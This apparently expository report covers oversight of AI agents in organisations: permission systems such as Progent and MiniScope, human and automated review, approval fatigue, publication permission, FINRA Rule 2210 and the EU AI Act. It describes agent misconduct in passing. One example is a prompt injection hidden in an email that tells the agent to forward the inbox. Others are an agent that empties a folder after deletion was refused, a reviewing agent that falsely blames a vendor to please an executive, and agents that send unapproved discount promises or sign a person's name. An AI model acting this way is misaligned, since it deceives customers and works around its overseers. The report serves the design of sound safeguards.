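Backups are less useful when an error goes unnoticed for a long time. If an agent enters a wrong price in a ledger in March and nobody notices until June, every backup made in between contains the error. Staff could restore a copy from before the error, but they would lose three months of legitimate changes. A log of individual changes works better here, because staff can reverse the wrong entry and keep the rest.

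### Systems that set the limits automatically

Writing separate permissions for every task would take a great deal of work. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a language model to write them and ordinary software to enforce them. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice:

1. The model writes a first set of rules that allow the agent only to search for that email.
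2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes new rules that allow the agent to read emails and post on Slack.
3. A program called a solver checks whether the new rules allow anything that the old ones did not. They do, so the change needs approval.
4. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes a rule that limits posts to that account, which takes effect automatically because it only removes permissions.
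5. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so the software blocks the call.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, Progent reduced the success rate of such attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and on a second benchmark from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. In both tests the system approved every request for wider permissions automatically, so the improvement did not depend on a careful user. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, the attack success rate fell to zero.

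On AgentDojo, 6 per cent of the rule changes needed approval, which Shi and colleagues consider a low burden. The burden could be higher on long tasks. If each change independently had a 6 per cent chance of needing approval, a task with ten changes would have a 46 per cent chance of interrupting the user at least once.

These results are about attacks and probably overstate how much Progent would reduce ordinary errors. An attack often requires an action unrelated to the task, such as forwarding an inbox to a stranger, while an ordinary error often uses the right tool on the right record with the wrong content. Progent's rule in the example limits who receives the Slack message but allows any text. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that the guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which people find hard to write.

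*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) chooses an agent's permissions without using a language model. It starts with the permissions that services such as Gmail and Slack already define, and treats a permission that covers more tools as broader. It then calculates the smallest set that covers the agent's plan and asks the user to approve any new permissions. MiniScope holds the user's credentials so that the agent never handles them, and forwards only permitted calls.

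When language models had to choose the smallest set of permissions instead, proprietary models achieved 70 to 83 per cent of the optimum and open ones 20 to 34 per cent. MiniScope added at most 7 per cent to running time. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation at a rate of 18 to 60 per cent, depending on the kind of user. That is better than asking about every call, but at the upper end a user might start approving the prompts without reading them. The tests also used synthetic user requests. MiniScope cannot stop an unnecessary call that falls within a permission the user has already granted, so an agent with permission to delete emails could delete the wrong one.

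*SkillScope* (2026) restricts what an agent can do through skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users add to it. It found that 6,590 of 68,312 real skills, nearly 10 per cent, could take actions beyond what the user's task required. Its restrictions reduced these actions by 88.56 per cent, and the agents could still complete legitimate tasks.

No common test compares these systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should measure wrongly blocked actions, delays and the burden on users as well as the share of attacks prevented. It would also help offices to know how many ordinary errors each system stops, but the headline results for Progent and SkillScope do not include this.

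### Objections to narrow access

Restricting an agent can make it less useful. If it can only read an inbox, its owner has to delete the messages, which may be most of the work. How much usefulness is lost depends on how precisely the limits fit the task. In the AgentDojo tests, a simpler defence chose a set of tools at the start and did not check the details of each call. It completed fewer tasks and stopped fewer attacks than Progent. Yue asked only for suggestions, so read-only access would have been enough.

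It can also be hard to predict which tools and data an agent will need. Nobody could know from the request about Alice's email that the task would involve Slack. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, recommends that an agent start with minimal permissions and request more when it needs them. This limits the agent's access for most of the task, but each request interrupts someone or requires a rule for approving it. An agent working overnight may have to wait until morning for approval.

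A task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. Suppose an agent could arrange a meeting if it had permission either to read every employee's calendar or to edit one shared calendar. Neither permission includes the other. The first exposes more private information, while the second allows the agent to delete appointments. Software can identify the less harmful option only after someone has decided how much each kind of harm matters, and a hospital and a marketing agency could reasonably decide differently.

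The most serious objection to least privilege is that a permitted action can still be wrong. An agent allowed to issue refunds of up to £50 can refuse a valid refund or pay £40 to someone who is owed nothing. Least privilege limits the size of such errors and the number of people they can affect, but the software that enforces it usually cannot determine whether a particular refund is justified. A person or another system has to compare the refund with the facts of the case.

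## Human and automated review of agents' work

In a review, a person or another system compares an agent's work with the facts and can reject or correct it. Organisations can arrange review in several ways:

- With an approval gate, the harness holds an action until a person or another system allows it. A wrong email that the reviewer catches never reaches the customer, but the correct emails have to wait too.
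- With sampling, the agent acts freely and a reviewer later checks a random selection of its work. This comes too late to stop the errors it finds, but it gives an estimate of the error rate and can expose a recurring fault.
- With escalation, software sends a reviewer only the actions that meet some trigger, such as a refund above £200 or a low confidence rating from the agent. Errors that match no trigger go through.

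A confidence trigger works only if the agent reports lower confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones, and many agents in the Princeton experiment did this poorly.

Suppose a fault puts a wrong date in one message in 100, and the agent sends 2,000 messages a day. A team that samples 50 messages a day and recognises four in five of the errors in its sample has a 33 per cent chance of finding the fault on any one day, and an 87 per cent chance within five days. By the end of the fifth day, about 100 customers would have received a wrong date.

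Some approval gates let reviewers change an agent's proposed action as well as accept or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two options in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. One asks a user to confirm the action, and the other hands control to a person, who can change the details or add information before the action takes place.

### How many errors get through

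If a share p of an agent's outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches a share d of the errors, then p × (1 − d) of the outputs are errors that get through. For example, if 500 of 10,000 messages are wrong (5 per cent) and the reviewer catches 400 of them (80 per cent), 100 wrong messages go out (1 per cent of the total). To reduce that number to ten, the reviewer would have to catch 98 per cent of the errors.

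Reviewers also reject correct work. If the same reviewer wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the 9,500 correct messages, 475 customers wait for no reason, and more than half of the rejections are mistakes.

Adding a second reviewer who also catches 80 per cent of errors would cut the 100 wrong messages to 20 if the two reviewers' misses are independent. But reviewers often miss the same things. Suppose three-quarters of all the original errors are obvious slips, which each reviewer catches 95 per cent of the time, and the rest involve a document that reviewers seldom open, so each catches only 35 per cent of them. Each reviewer still catches 80 per cent overall, but about 54 wrong messages get past both. If the two always miss the same errors, all 100 get through. A second reviewer is therefore more useful if given different evidence, such as the pricing committee's decision, than if given another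 copy of the same email.

### Managers checking documents

Real catch rates can be far below 80 per cent. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23 per cent of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. In a second session, managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with built-in errors, which were job descriptions for those in human resources and budgets for those in finance.

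The researchers randomly varied what they told managers about who wrote the drafts. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had written the drafts, and some that a human employee called Alex had. The drafts were the same in each case. The analysis covers the 813 managers who finished and passed an attention check.

Across the whole sample, the description made no detectable difference to how well managers reviewed. Those in the AI-tool group caught about 41 per cent of the errors. At that rate, managers would miss 295 of the 500 wrong messages in the earlier example.

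The description did matter to managers whose organisations already had AI agents on their charts:

| Managers with AI agents on the chart | Told "AI tool" | Change when told "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 37% | Down 7 points |
| Overall accuracy score | 0.44 | Down 0.07 |
| Asked for a further review that could cost them money | 50% | Up 22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | Down 9 points |
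| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | Up 8 points |

The accuracy score, known as F1, combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged passages that were errors. There was no similar drop when managers believed that a human employee had written the drafts. Wiles suggests in The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* that managers feel responsible for the mistakes of their staff and tools, but see an AI employee's mistakes as someone else's responsibility.

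The experiment paid managers for requesting help if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and penalised them if they had caught more. With the AI-employee description, this subgroup's choices matched their actual performance about 17 percentage points more often, so the extra requests for review were not simply a way to avoid work. However, passing a document on helps only if the next person reads it carefully.

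The subgroup result needs to be replicated before a company relies on it. If 23 per cent of the final sample had agents on their charts, each description went to only about 60 such managers. Companies also chose whether to list agents, and those that did were larger and keener on AI. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and personal use of AI did not produce the same pattern, but some other difference might. Their paper is still labelled preliminary. It dates the experiment to January 2025, a year before the dates in the AEA RCT Registry's entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*.

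BCG's popular summary, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), states that managers identified 18 per cent fewer errors when the AI was called an employee, but omits that this happened only in the subgroup. The original paper reports a 16 per cent fall in the accuracy score. The share of errors caught fell by about 19 per cent, from 37 to 30 per cent.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system did not flag. For example, a manager makes an error of commission by approving an unjustified refund because the agent recommended it, and an error of omission by overlooking a missing condition in a contract because the agent's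 summary left it out.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An approval screen with a one-click "approve" button and a long form for corrections may therefore lead reviewers to approve mistakes.

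The size of the bias varies between groups. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people switched to an AI's wrong answer in an identification task. The rate was 9.0 per cent for the general public and 3.9 per cent for cadets at the US Military Academy. The test covered only errors of commission, so it does not show whether the cadets were also better at noticing what the AI had missed.

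In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 attempts when they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking whether they were sure would have revealed few of the misses. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

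Programming skill made more difference than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the defects and beginners 17 per cent, while participants who often used agents did no better than the others. Participants improved from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed.

A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. When the silent defect came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and overall participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

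### Approving requests one after another

An agent that asks permission for each step can produce hundreds of requests a day. People eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so a careful user would approve most of them too. To find out how people respond to a harmful one, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

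Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, which automatically checks each action before it runs, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the automated check the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, whereas a developer might be more careful with a live customer database. The published results also don't include how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, so readers can't judge the full drawbacks of using it.

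In a smaller randomised study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people also approved many actions they should have refused. Participants who reviewed an agent's actions as they came up approved 40 per cent of the requests that went beyond the task, while those who had written rules in advance approved 67 per cent of the overreaching requests that their rules referred to them. The two groups did not see the same mix of requests, so the gap does not prove that writing rules made people less careful. But among the first 94 participants analysed, the group with rules also blocked 25 percentage points less overreach in total.

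Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests, according to Anthropic. This may be because a plan is easier to judge than an isolated command, or because people often change their minds about what they want. If the second explanation is right, the higher rate is not evidence that users catch more errors.

### When output outgrows review

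Approval fatigue affects individual reviewers, but a whole organisation can also run short of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the software, and merging it adds the change to the product.

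The company reached the goal after ten months. He and colleagues attribute a gain of roughly 1.5 times to the developers' use of AI and the rest to company-wide trends. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
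|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | 19% | 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

Human reviewers did more work than before. Because the total number of pull requests had tripled, the number that received a human comment rose by about two-thirds. But the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. Reviewers can read carefully and still approve without comment, but this pattern is what one would expect if they were short of time.

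The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written work, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

The study therefore supports the worry that AI can produce work faster than people can review it, but not the worry that quality then collapses. It leaves open whether quality declined gradually, because developers only revert flaws that someone notices, and people were reviewing a smaller share of the changes. Reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, though more slowly than the number of pull requests. He and colleagues had no data on service failures or on how hard the code had become to maintain. They also studied a single company with generous AI budgets, where developers could test and undo most changes,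 whereas a company cannot undo a wrong email it has sent to a customer.

Human review is also less common among the heaviest users of AI in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, but fewer than 30 per cent of those from "fleet operators", the contributors whose work showed the most automation. People already reviewed only about 50 per cent of that group's pull requests in early 2024, so AI does not explain the whole difference.

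### Automated reviewers

Software can check every action without getting tired, so it may help where reviewers are scarce. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), which surveyed and interviewed developers, found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulties caused by a larger volume of code. Developers also had to check the AI's comments. Of those who used AI in this part of their work, 89 per cent checked whether comments posted on code they were reviewing were valid.

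The two kinds of reviewer can also miss the same errors. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only six of the 116. Together they would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone. If their misses had been independent, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116.

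An automated reviewer can also inspect a whole workflow after it has finished. Ma and colleagues built an auditor that must cite the log steps supporting each finding. It caught the planted failure in all 44 test logs that contained one, but it also reported a problem in 33 of the 56 logs without a planted failure.

Those 33 reports are not all false alarms, because the 56 logs were free only of the failure under study. For example, a compensation workflow can stay within the $40 limit even if an agent skips a required check, and the auditor was free to report the skipped check. In later audits of the repaired workflows, Ma and colleagues judged 14 of 30 such additional findings to be related risks, 14 to be ordinary operational failures and two to be leads without enough evidence. Those audits covered different logs, so it remains uncertain how many of the 33 reports were correct.

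Even correct findings take time to deal with. Suppose 5 per cent of a company's 10,000 logs contain the failure it is looking for. At the same rates, the auditor would flag all 500 of those logs and about 5,600 others. Staff would have to rank the findings by seriousness or limit what the auditor looks for.

The choice of model and instructions also matters. With the same instructions, DeepSeek V4 Pro found all 44 planted failures but Grok 4.20 Reasoning found only 18. Requiring the auditor to cite evidence made its findings much easier to check. Software could match 80 of the original auditor's 81 findings to steps in the log, compared with 42 of 87 when the same model was simply asked for a written audit. Somebody still has to judge whether the cited steps support each finding.

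### When a reviewing agent defers to an executive

An automated reviewer may also rely too much on whoever made the claim it is checking. Ma and colleagues tested this with a simulated technical incident that started inside the company. Someone wrongly reported that an outside vendor was to blame. Before publishing its conclusion, a reviewing agent could open the records that showed the true cause.

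The agent falsely blamed the vendor in 20.0 per cent of 120 runs when the claim came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer, and in 1.7 per cent when an intern made the same claim. Six of the ten models made this error at least once when the claim came from the vice-president.

Most of the difference came from runs in which the agent had not looked at the evidence. In the vice-president's condition, it opened none of the relevant records in 26 runs and blamed the vendor in 23 of those, compared with one of the other 94. In the intern's condition, it opened none in only three runs. Because the agent chose whether to look, these figures do not prove that opening a record would have prevented every error, but they suggest putting a safeguard at that step.

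A further 48 runs tested the reporter's title separately from their power over the reviewer's staffing and performance assessment. Power raised the error rate by 25 percentage points, while the title alone did not raise it. The runs used only three models, and the result could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Ma and colleagues repaired the workflow by requiring a separate check of the evidence before the agent could record an official cause. The repaired workflow produced no false accusations against the vendor in 20 new runs. But they used only one model, and a closely related model had made no such error even before the repair. A company could also hide the reporter's name and rank from the reviewing agent, which needs neither to read the records.

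### What a reviewer needs

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a reviewer needs to judge an action may lie outside the request. A $10 payment to a customer looks harmless unless the approval screen also shows that the customer has already received the quarterly maximum. The same paper cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the system carries out. An approval should therefore apply to one exact recipient, amount and text, and lapse if any of them changes.

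A rejection can be ambiguous. If someone refuses to let an agent delete a folder, the agent may try to empty it instead. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting users choose whether to reject a single action or the whole approach.

Showing reviewers the agent's answer last can also help. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it. A refund reviewer could use the order to work out what the customer is owed before seeing the agent's figure. This takes longer than clicking "approve", so it suits large refunds better than small ones.

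Organisations also need to test whether their reviewers catch errors. Approval logs cannot show this, because a careful approval and a careless one leave the same record, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing agents in drug development, treats human review as a safeguard that needs testing like any other. Organisations can test it by adding known errors to the review queue and removing them before they can do harm. If a reviewer catches 40 out of 50, their true catch rate is probably between 67 and 89 per cent.

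### Reviewing everything or only some of it

Mandatory human review requires a person to approve every action of a given kind. Its main advantage is that nobody has to know in advance which actions will go wrong. Escalation rules are written for the errors people expect, and an agent may be confident when it is wrong. In the discount workflow, a rule that escalated only emails with large sums or angry customers would have let through a polite message with a false claim of approval. A person may also know something that no record contains, such as a promise made by phone. A reviewer who catches only 40 per cent of errors still prevents some harm, and having a named approver makes someone accountable for the decision.

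The argument for selective review is that mandatory review exhausts reviewers' attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. Its model suggests that the second system can be less safe because a tired reviewer starts to approve everything. The study used calculations on scored data and did not test real reviewers, but the fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with this result.

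At those two rates, selective review would catch more errors than full review if the selection contained more than about 30 per cent of all the errors. Suppose there are 500 errors and the selection contains 300. A person who reviews only the selected actions catches 17 per cent of the 300, or 51, while one who reviews everything catches 5 per cent of the 500, or 25. Both results are poor, and a supporter of mandatory review could reply that the company should hire more people and give each of them less to read. The choice depends largely on how many actions each reviewer has to check and how well the software can pick out the risky ones.

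Mandatory review is the better choice for actions that are rare, serious and hard to undo, if the reviewer has the time and evidence to judge them. Signing a contract, dismissing an employee, making a large payment and deleting live data are examples. Despite its results, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Public statements also raise the question of who may speak for the organisation.

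Selective review suits frequent actions that do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as filing documents, copying invoice totals or updating internal notes. It also suits small refunds if a daily limit caps the total loss. Having a person approve each action would cost more than many of the errors, and the reviewer would probably soon stop reading what they approved.

It is harder to decide how to review customer support messages because there are many of them and they can't be recalled once sent. A company could have software compare every reply with the customer's record, require a person to approve any promise or exception to policy, and have someone check a random sample of the replies that weren't flagged. Without that sample, the company would learn about errors in unflagged replies only from complaints. If 8 of 400 sampled replies are wrong, the error rate among unflagged replies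 is about 2 per cent, and the company can read those eight to decide what else to flag.

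## Permission to send and publish

Publication permission is the right to send or publish in an organisation's name. A company can grant it separately from the ability to write, for example by letting an agent write replies to customers but not send them. Most employers already treat their staff this way. A junior accountant has an email account and could write a paragraph about the annual results, but may not send it to a newspaper.

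An agent can send or publish something it shouldn't even when its tools and data are restricted. With accurate records and a tool that can email only one customer, the sales agent in the simulated office could still promise a discount that nobody with authority has approved. A true message can also be wrong to send, like the thank-you email to Rob Pike.

A useful permission to send or publish specifies the kinds of message, the recipients and the commitments it covers, as in "may answer existing customers' questions about delivery dates, but may not offer money". A permission such as "may use email" only describes access to a tool.

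### Five arrangements

The table runs from the strictest arrangement to the loosest.

| Arrangement | What happens to a message | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | The agent saves a draft, and an employee sends it from their own account | Staff handle every message |
| A named person releases it | The harness holds the message until a particular person approves it | Messages wait for that person |
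| Free sending within set bounds | The agent writes to listed recipients or fills in approved templates, and a person handles the rest | Someone has to maintain the lists and templates |
| Delayed sending | The message leaves after a set time unless someone stops it | Correct replies are late too |
| Free sending with sampling | The message leaves at once, and a reviewer later checks a selection | Recipients see the errors first |

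A draft email might tell a customer that the company has approved an 18 per cent discount when the pricing committee has not received a request for one.

If the agent can only save drafts, the email stays unsent until a salesperson opens it. But the salesperson wants the renewal and the customer record lists the request as "reviewed", so someone who was not at the meeting could easily send the draft unchanged.

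If a named person must release the email, the company can choose someone who can see the committee's decisions, such as its secretary, who would find no application on file. This works only if that person has time to check. A secretary who has to release hundreds of messages a day is likely to develop approval fatigue.

A list of permitted recipients mainly protects strangers. It would not stop the false email to the customer, who is on the list. AI Village later made a rule that its agents could email only people who had contacted them first, which would have kept them from emailing Pike. But Heifer International had replied to two of the agents, so those two could have kept sending the charity false claims. The rule was also only an instruction. A mail server that rejects unlisted addresses would enforce it.

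Templates control the wording. One might read, "Our pricing committee has to approve this discount and has not yet done so." The agent could send a second template, for approved discounts, only if it supplied a decision number that software found in the committee's own system. The agent might still pick the wrong template, and a customer with an unusual question would get an answer that doesn't fit or have to wait for a person.

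Delaying a message helps only if a person or a program checks it before it leaves. If a sales manager looks at the outbox every four hours, a one-hour delay lets the manager see only about a quarter of the messages in time. The delay is more useful if software compares any mention of a discount with the committee's decisions before the message is sent. Recalling a message after delivery is much less dependable. Some email systems can withdraw a message from colleagues' inboxes, but not from a customer's inbox at another company.

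If the agent can send emails freely, the customer receives the false one. If the company checks one message in ten at random, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody checks this email. Sampling is better at exposing common faults. If a quarter of all discount emails were wrong, roughly the rate in the simulation, a random sample of ten of them would contain at least one wrong email about 94 per cent of the time.

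Agent products leave much of this choice to the organisations that use them. Where a product such as Amazon's Bedrock Agents asks for confirmation, the prompt goes to the agent's user, who may have no authority to promise a discount.

### Routes that are easy to overlook

An agent can publish without sending an email in the ordinary sense. A company that blocks its agent's outgoing mail may leave several other routes open:

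- Calendar invitations: adding an outside guest usually emails them the event's title and description, and so does changing the event. An agent that names a meeting "Renewal call, discount approved" has told the customer about the discount.
- Code repositories: in a public repository, anyone can read the comments, the proposed changes and the notes attached to them. If the owner later makes a private repository public, its history usually becomes public too.
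- Shared documents: if a client has a link to a file, each edit reaches the client as soon as the agent makes it.
- Automatic replies: an agent that sets one out-of-office message has in effect written to everyone who emails that address until somebody turns it off.
- Customer portals: if the portal displays the status field of the customer record, the word "reviewed" reaches the customer without any message at all.

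A company can find these routes by listing every place where the agent can write, then checking which outsiders can read each one now and which might get access later. The permission should cover every destination that outsiders can see, because a rule that covers only the email tool would miss all five routes.

### Approval by type and audience: FINRA Rule 2210

US brokers already work under a rule that ties approval to the kind of message and the number of recipients. The rule, *2210. Communications with the Public*, comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation that oversees brokers. It divides written messages into three categories.

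| Category | Recipients | Approval before use? |
|---|---|---|
| Retail communication | More than 25 retail investors within 30 days | Yes, by a registered principal, a supervisor with the right qualification |
| Correspondence | 25 or fewer retail investors within 30 days | No, but the firm must supervise and review it |
| Institutional communication | Only institutions, such as government bodies and large employee benefit plans | Not always, if the firm has written procedures, trains its staff and follows up |

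Because the count covers 30 days, a firm cannot avoid approval by sending 20 copies of an advertisement one week and another 20 the next. Some retail communications are exempt from prior approval, including posts in interactive online forums and messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products. The firm must keep a copy of each retail communication, with the dates it was used and the name of the principal who approved it. If no principal approved it, the firm must record the name of the person who prepared or distributed it.

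The categories are hard to apply to agents. If a firm sends one advertisement to 1,000 customers, a principal has to approve it. But an agent could write 1,000 differently worded emails that make the same offer, and the definitions do not state how different two messages must be to count separately. A firm that treated each email as correspondence could reach the same audience without prior approval.

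FINRA explains in its answers to common questions that a chatbot's messages may fall into any of the three categories, and that a firm is responsible for its communications whether a person or an AI system wrote them. The guidance now draws fine distinctions. If a broker holds an online meeting with more than 25 retail investors, a principal must approve any file promoting a new mutual fund before the broker posts it in the chat. The broker needs no prior approval to draw a diagram on the meeting's whiteboard in answer to a question from the audience.

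FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual oversight report of 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The agents section, published as FINRA's *GenAI*, lists the risks of agents acting without human approval and exceeding the authority their users intended. It suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee an agent and how to track and restrict what it does. Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, repeats these risks in a later article, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, and adds that his observations create no new requirements.

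FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), published on 9 July, proposes a larger change, which would end the blanket requirement for prior approval of retail communications. Each firm would write its own procedures for deciding which messages a principal must approve, based on factors such as how complex the product is, whether the message makes a recommendation, how the firm distributes it and whether similar messages have caused problems. For AI-generated messages, firms could also consider the qualifications of the people who supervise or validate the tool. Where a firm dropped prior approval, it would have to train staff, monitor messages and follow up.

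FINRA gives two reasons that concern AI: it is hard to know in advance which category a generated message belongs to, and AI can produce many messages very quickly. Comments on the proposal closed on 11 September 2026. The change to Rule 2210 that US regulators approved on 15 October is separate and concerns performance projections, as National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule 2210 Amendment Allowing Projected Performance and Targeted Returns* explains.

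### Fast service or prior approval

The case for looser rules is that approval takes staff time and makes customers wait. If an agent writes 2,000 replies a day and each takes two minutes to check, the company needs more than eight full-time reviewers. A customer with a blocked bank card may suffer more from a slow reply than from a slightly inaccurate one.

The FINRA notice also shows that approved messages often break the rules. Between 2023 and 2025, firms filed 172,898 retail communications with the regulator after first using them. FINRA staff judged 10 per cent noncompliant, even though a principal has to approve every communication before the firm files it. Among the 4,501 that firms filed before first use, 24 per cent were noncompliant. Most of these came from new firms, which had 889 noncompliant communications among their 1,295 first-year filings. Without the new firms' filings,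 the share is about 6 per cent.

Without a comparison group of unapproved messages, these numbers do not measure how many faults the principals removed, so they do not prove that approval is useless. A filing can also be noncompliant because it lacks a required disclosure, even if it contains nothing false.

Checking afterwards has its own drawback, because a misleading advertisement could circulate for five weeks before the firm heard from the regulator. Firms have ten business days to file communications that must be filed after use, and in 2025 FINRA's staff took another 15 business days on average to review each one. Corso (2026) reports in *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications* that a coalition of state regulators has urged FINRA to monitor brokers' use of AI and social media more closely.

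A specialist in financial models, writing in a personal capacity, raises a different objection in *Sarthak Gupta Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*. Gupta argues that the choice between prior approval and risk-based supervision is the wrong question, and that the right one is whether a firm can demonstrate control over the system that produces its messages. Evidence of that control would help a firm decide how much freedom to give an agent, but it would not show whether the pricing committee had approved a particular discount.

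The speed argument is strongest for messages that report a fact from a reliable record, such as the location of a parcel, and weaker for promises. A customer loses little by waiting a day to learn whether a discount is approved, but a false approval can harm the organisation whether it honours the discount or withdraws it. The number of recipients also matters, because a single approval check can stop an error from reaching all 10,000 recipients of a letter.

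### Article 50 and the labelling of AI-written text

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach. Article 50 requires disclosure and does not require anyone to approve a message. Reed Smith, a law firm, lists four sets of duties that apply from 2 August 2026:

- Article 50(1) covers AI that interacts directly with people. Its provider, the company that supplies the system, must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI.
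- Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text as AI-generated.
- Article 50(3) covers systems that recognise emotions or categorise people by biometric data.
- Article 50(4) applies to deployers, the organisations that use a system. They must disclose deepfakes, and also AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest.

Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, according to EY's *AI Act and Digital Omnibus*. The European Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July. They are non-binding but intended to shape how national authorities enforce the rules, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*. In its press release on the guidelines, the European Commission (2026) names both AI agents and chatbots as systems that interact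 with people.

According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, text on matters of public interest needs no disclosure if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that analysed the draft guidelines, concluded that having someone "check" the text would not qualify without substantive oversight and clear accountability. A manager who approves 500 posts a day without reading them would probably not meet that standard.

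The discount email falls outside this part of the law because a private message to one customer does not inform the public. If the agent deals with the customer directly, Article 50(1) is the relevant duty. If a salesperson reads the agent's draft and sends it personally, the customer is arguably dealing with a person, and the duty may not apply. Article 50 does not require the statement about the discount to be true in either case.

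People disagree about whether such labels reduce harm. A label can prompt the recipient to check an important claim and prevent a false impression of who is speaking. Some of Cursor's customers complained that the company had not been open about its support bot, Sam. The agent Cass signed Hannah Fry's name on a letter to a member of Parliament, and a label would have shown the politician that Fry might not have written it.

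The opposing view is that a label shifts the work of checking, and perhaps the blame, to the recipient. The customer in the discount case cannot look up the committee's decisions, so they can't act on a line at the bottom reading "AI can make mistakes". If the same line appears under every message, it also doesn't show which ones are wrong. The email to Pike included the model's name, but this did not make it more welcome, and it led some readers to blame Anthropic, which had not sent the email.

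Regulators have so far held firms responsible for text written by AI. FINRA does so for brokers, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority takes a similar position. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance even when another company supplied the system. The authority also expects AI providers to back their disclaimers with operational safeguards.

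Labels are therefore most useful for identifying the sender and are a poor substitute for checking the content. A company can make a label more helpful by naming the organisation responsible, saying how to reach a person and stating what is still undecided. A notice such as "The pricing committee has not yet approved this discount" protects the customer better than a general warning about AI.

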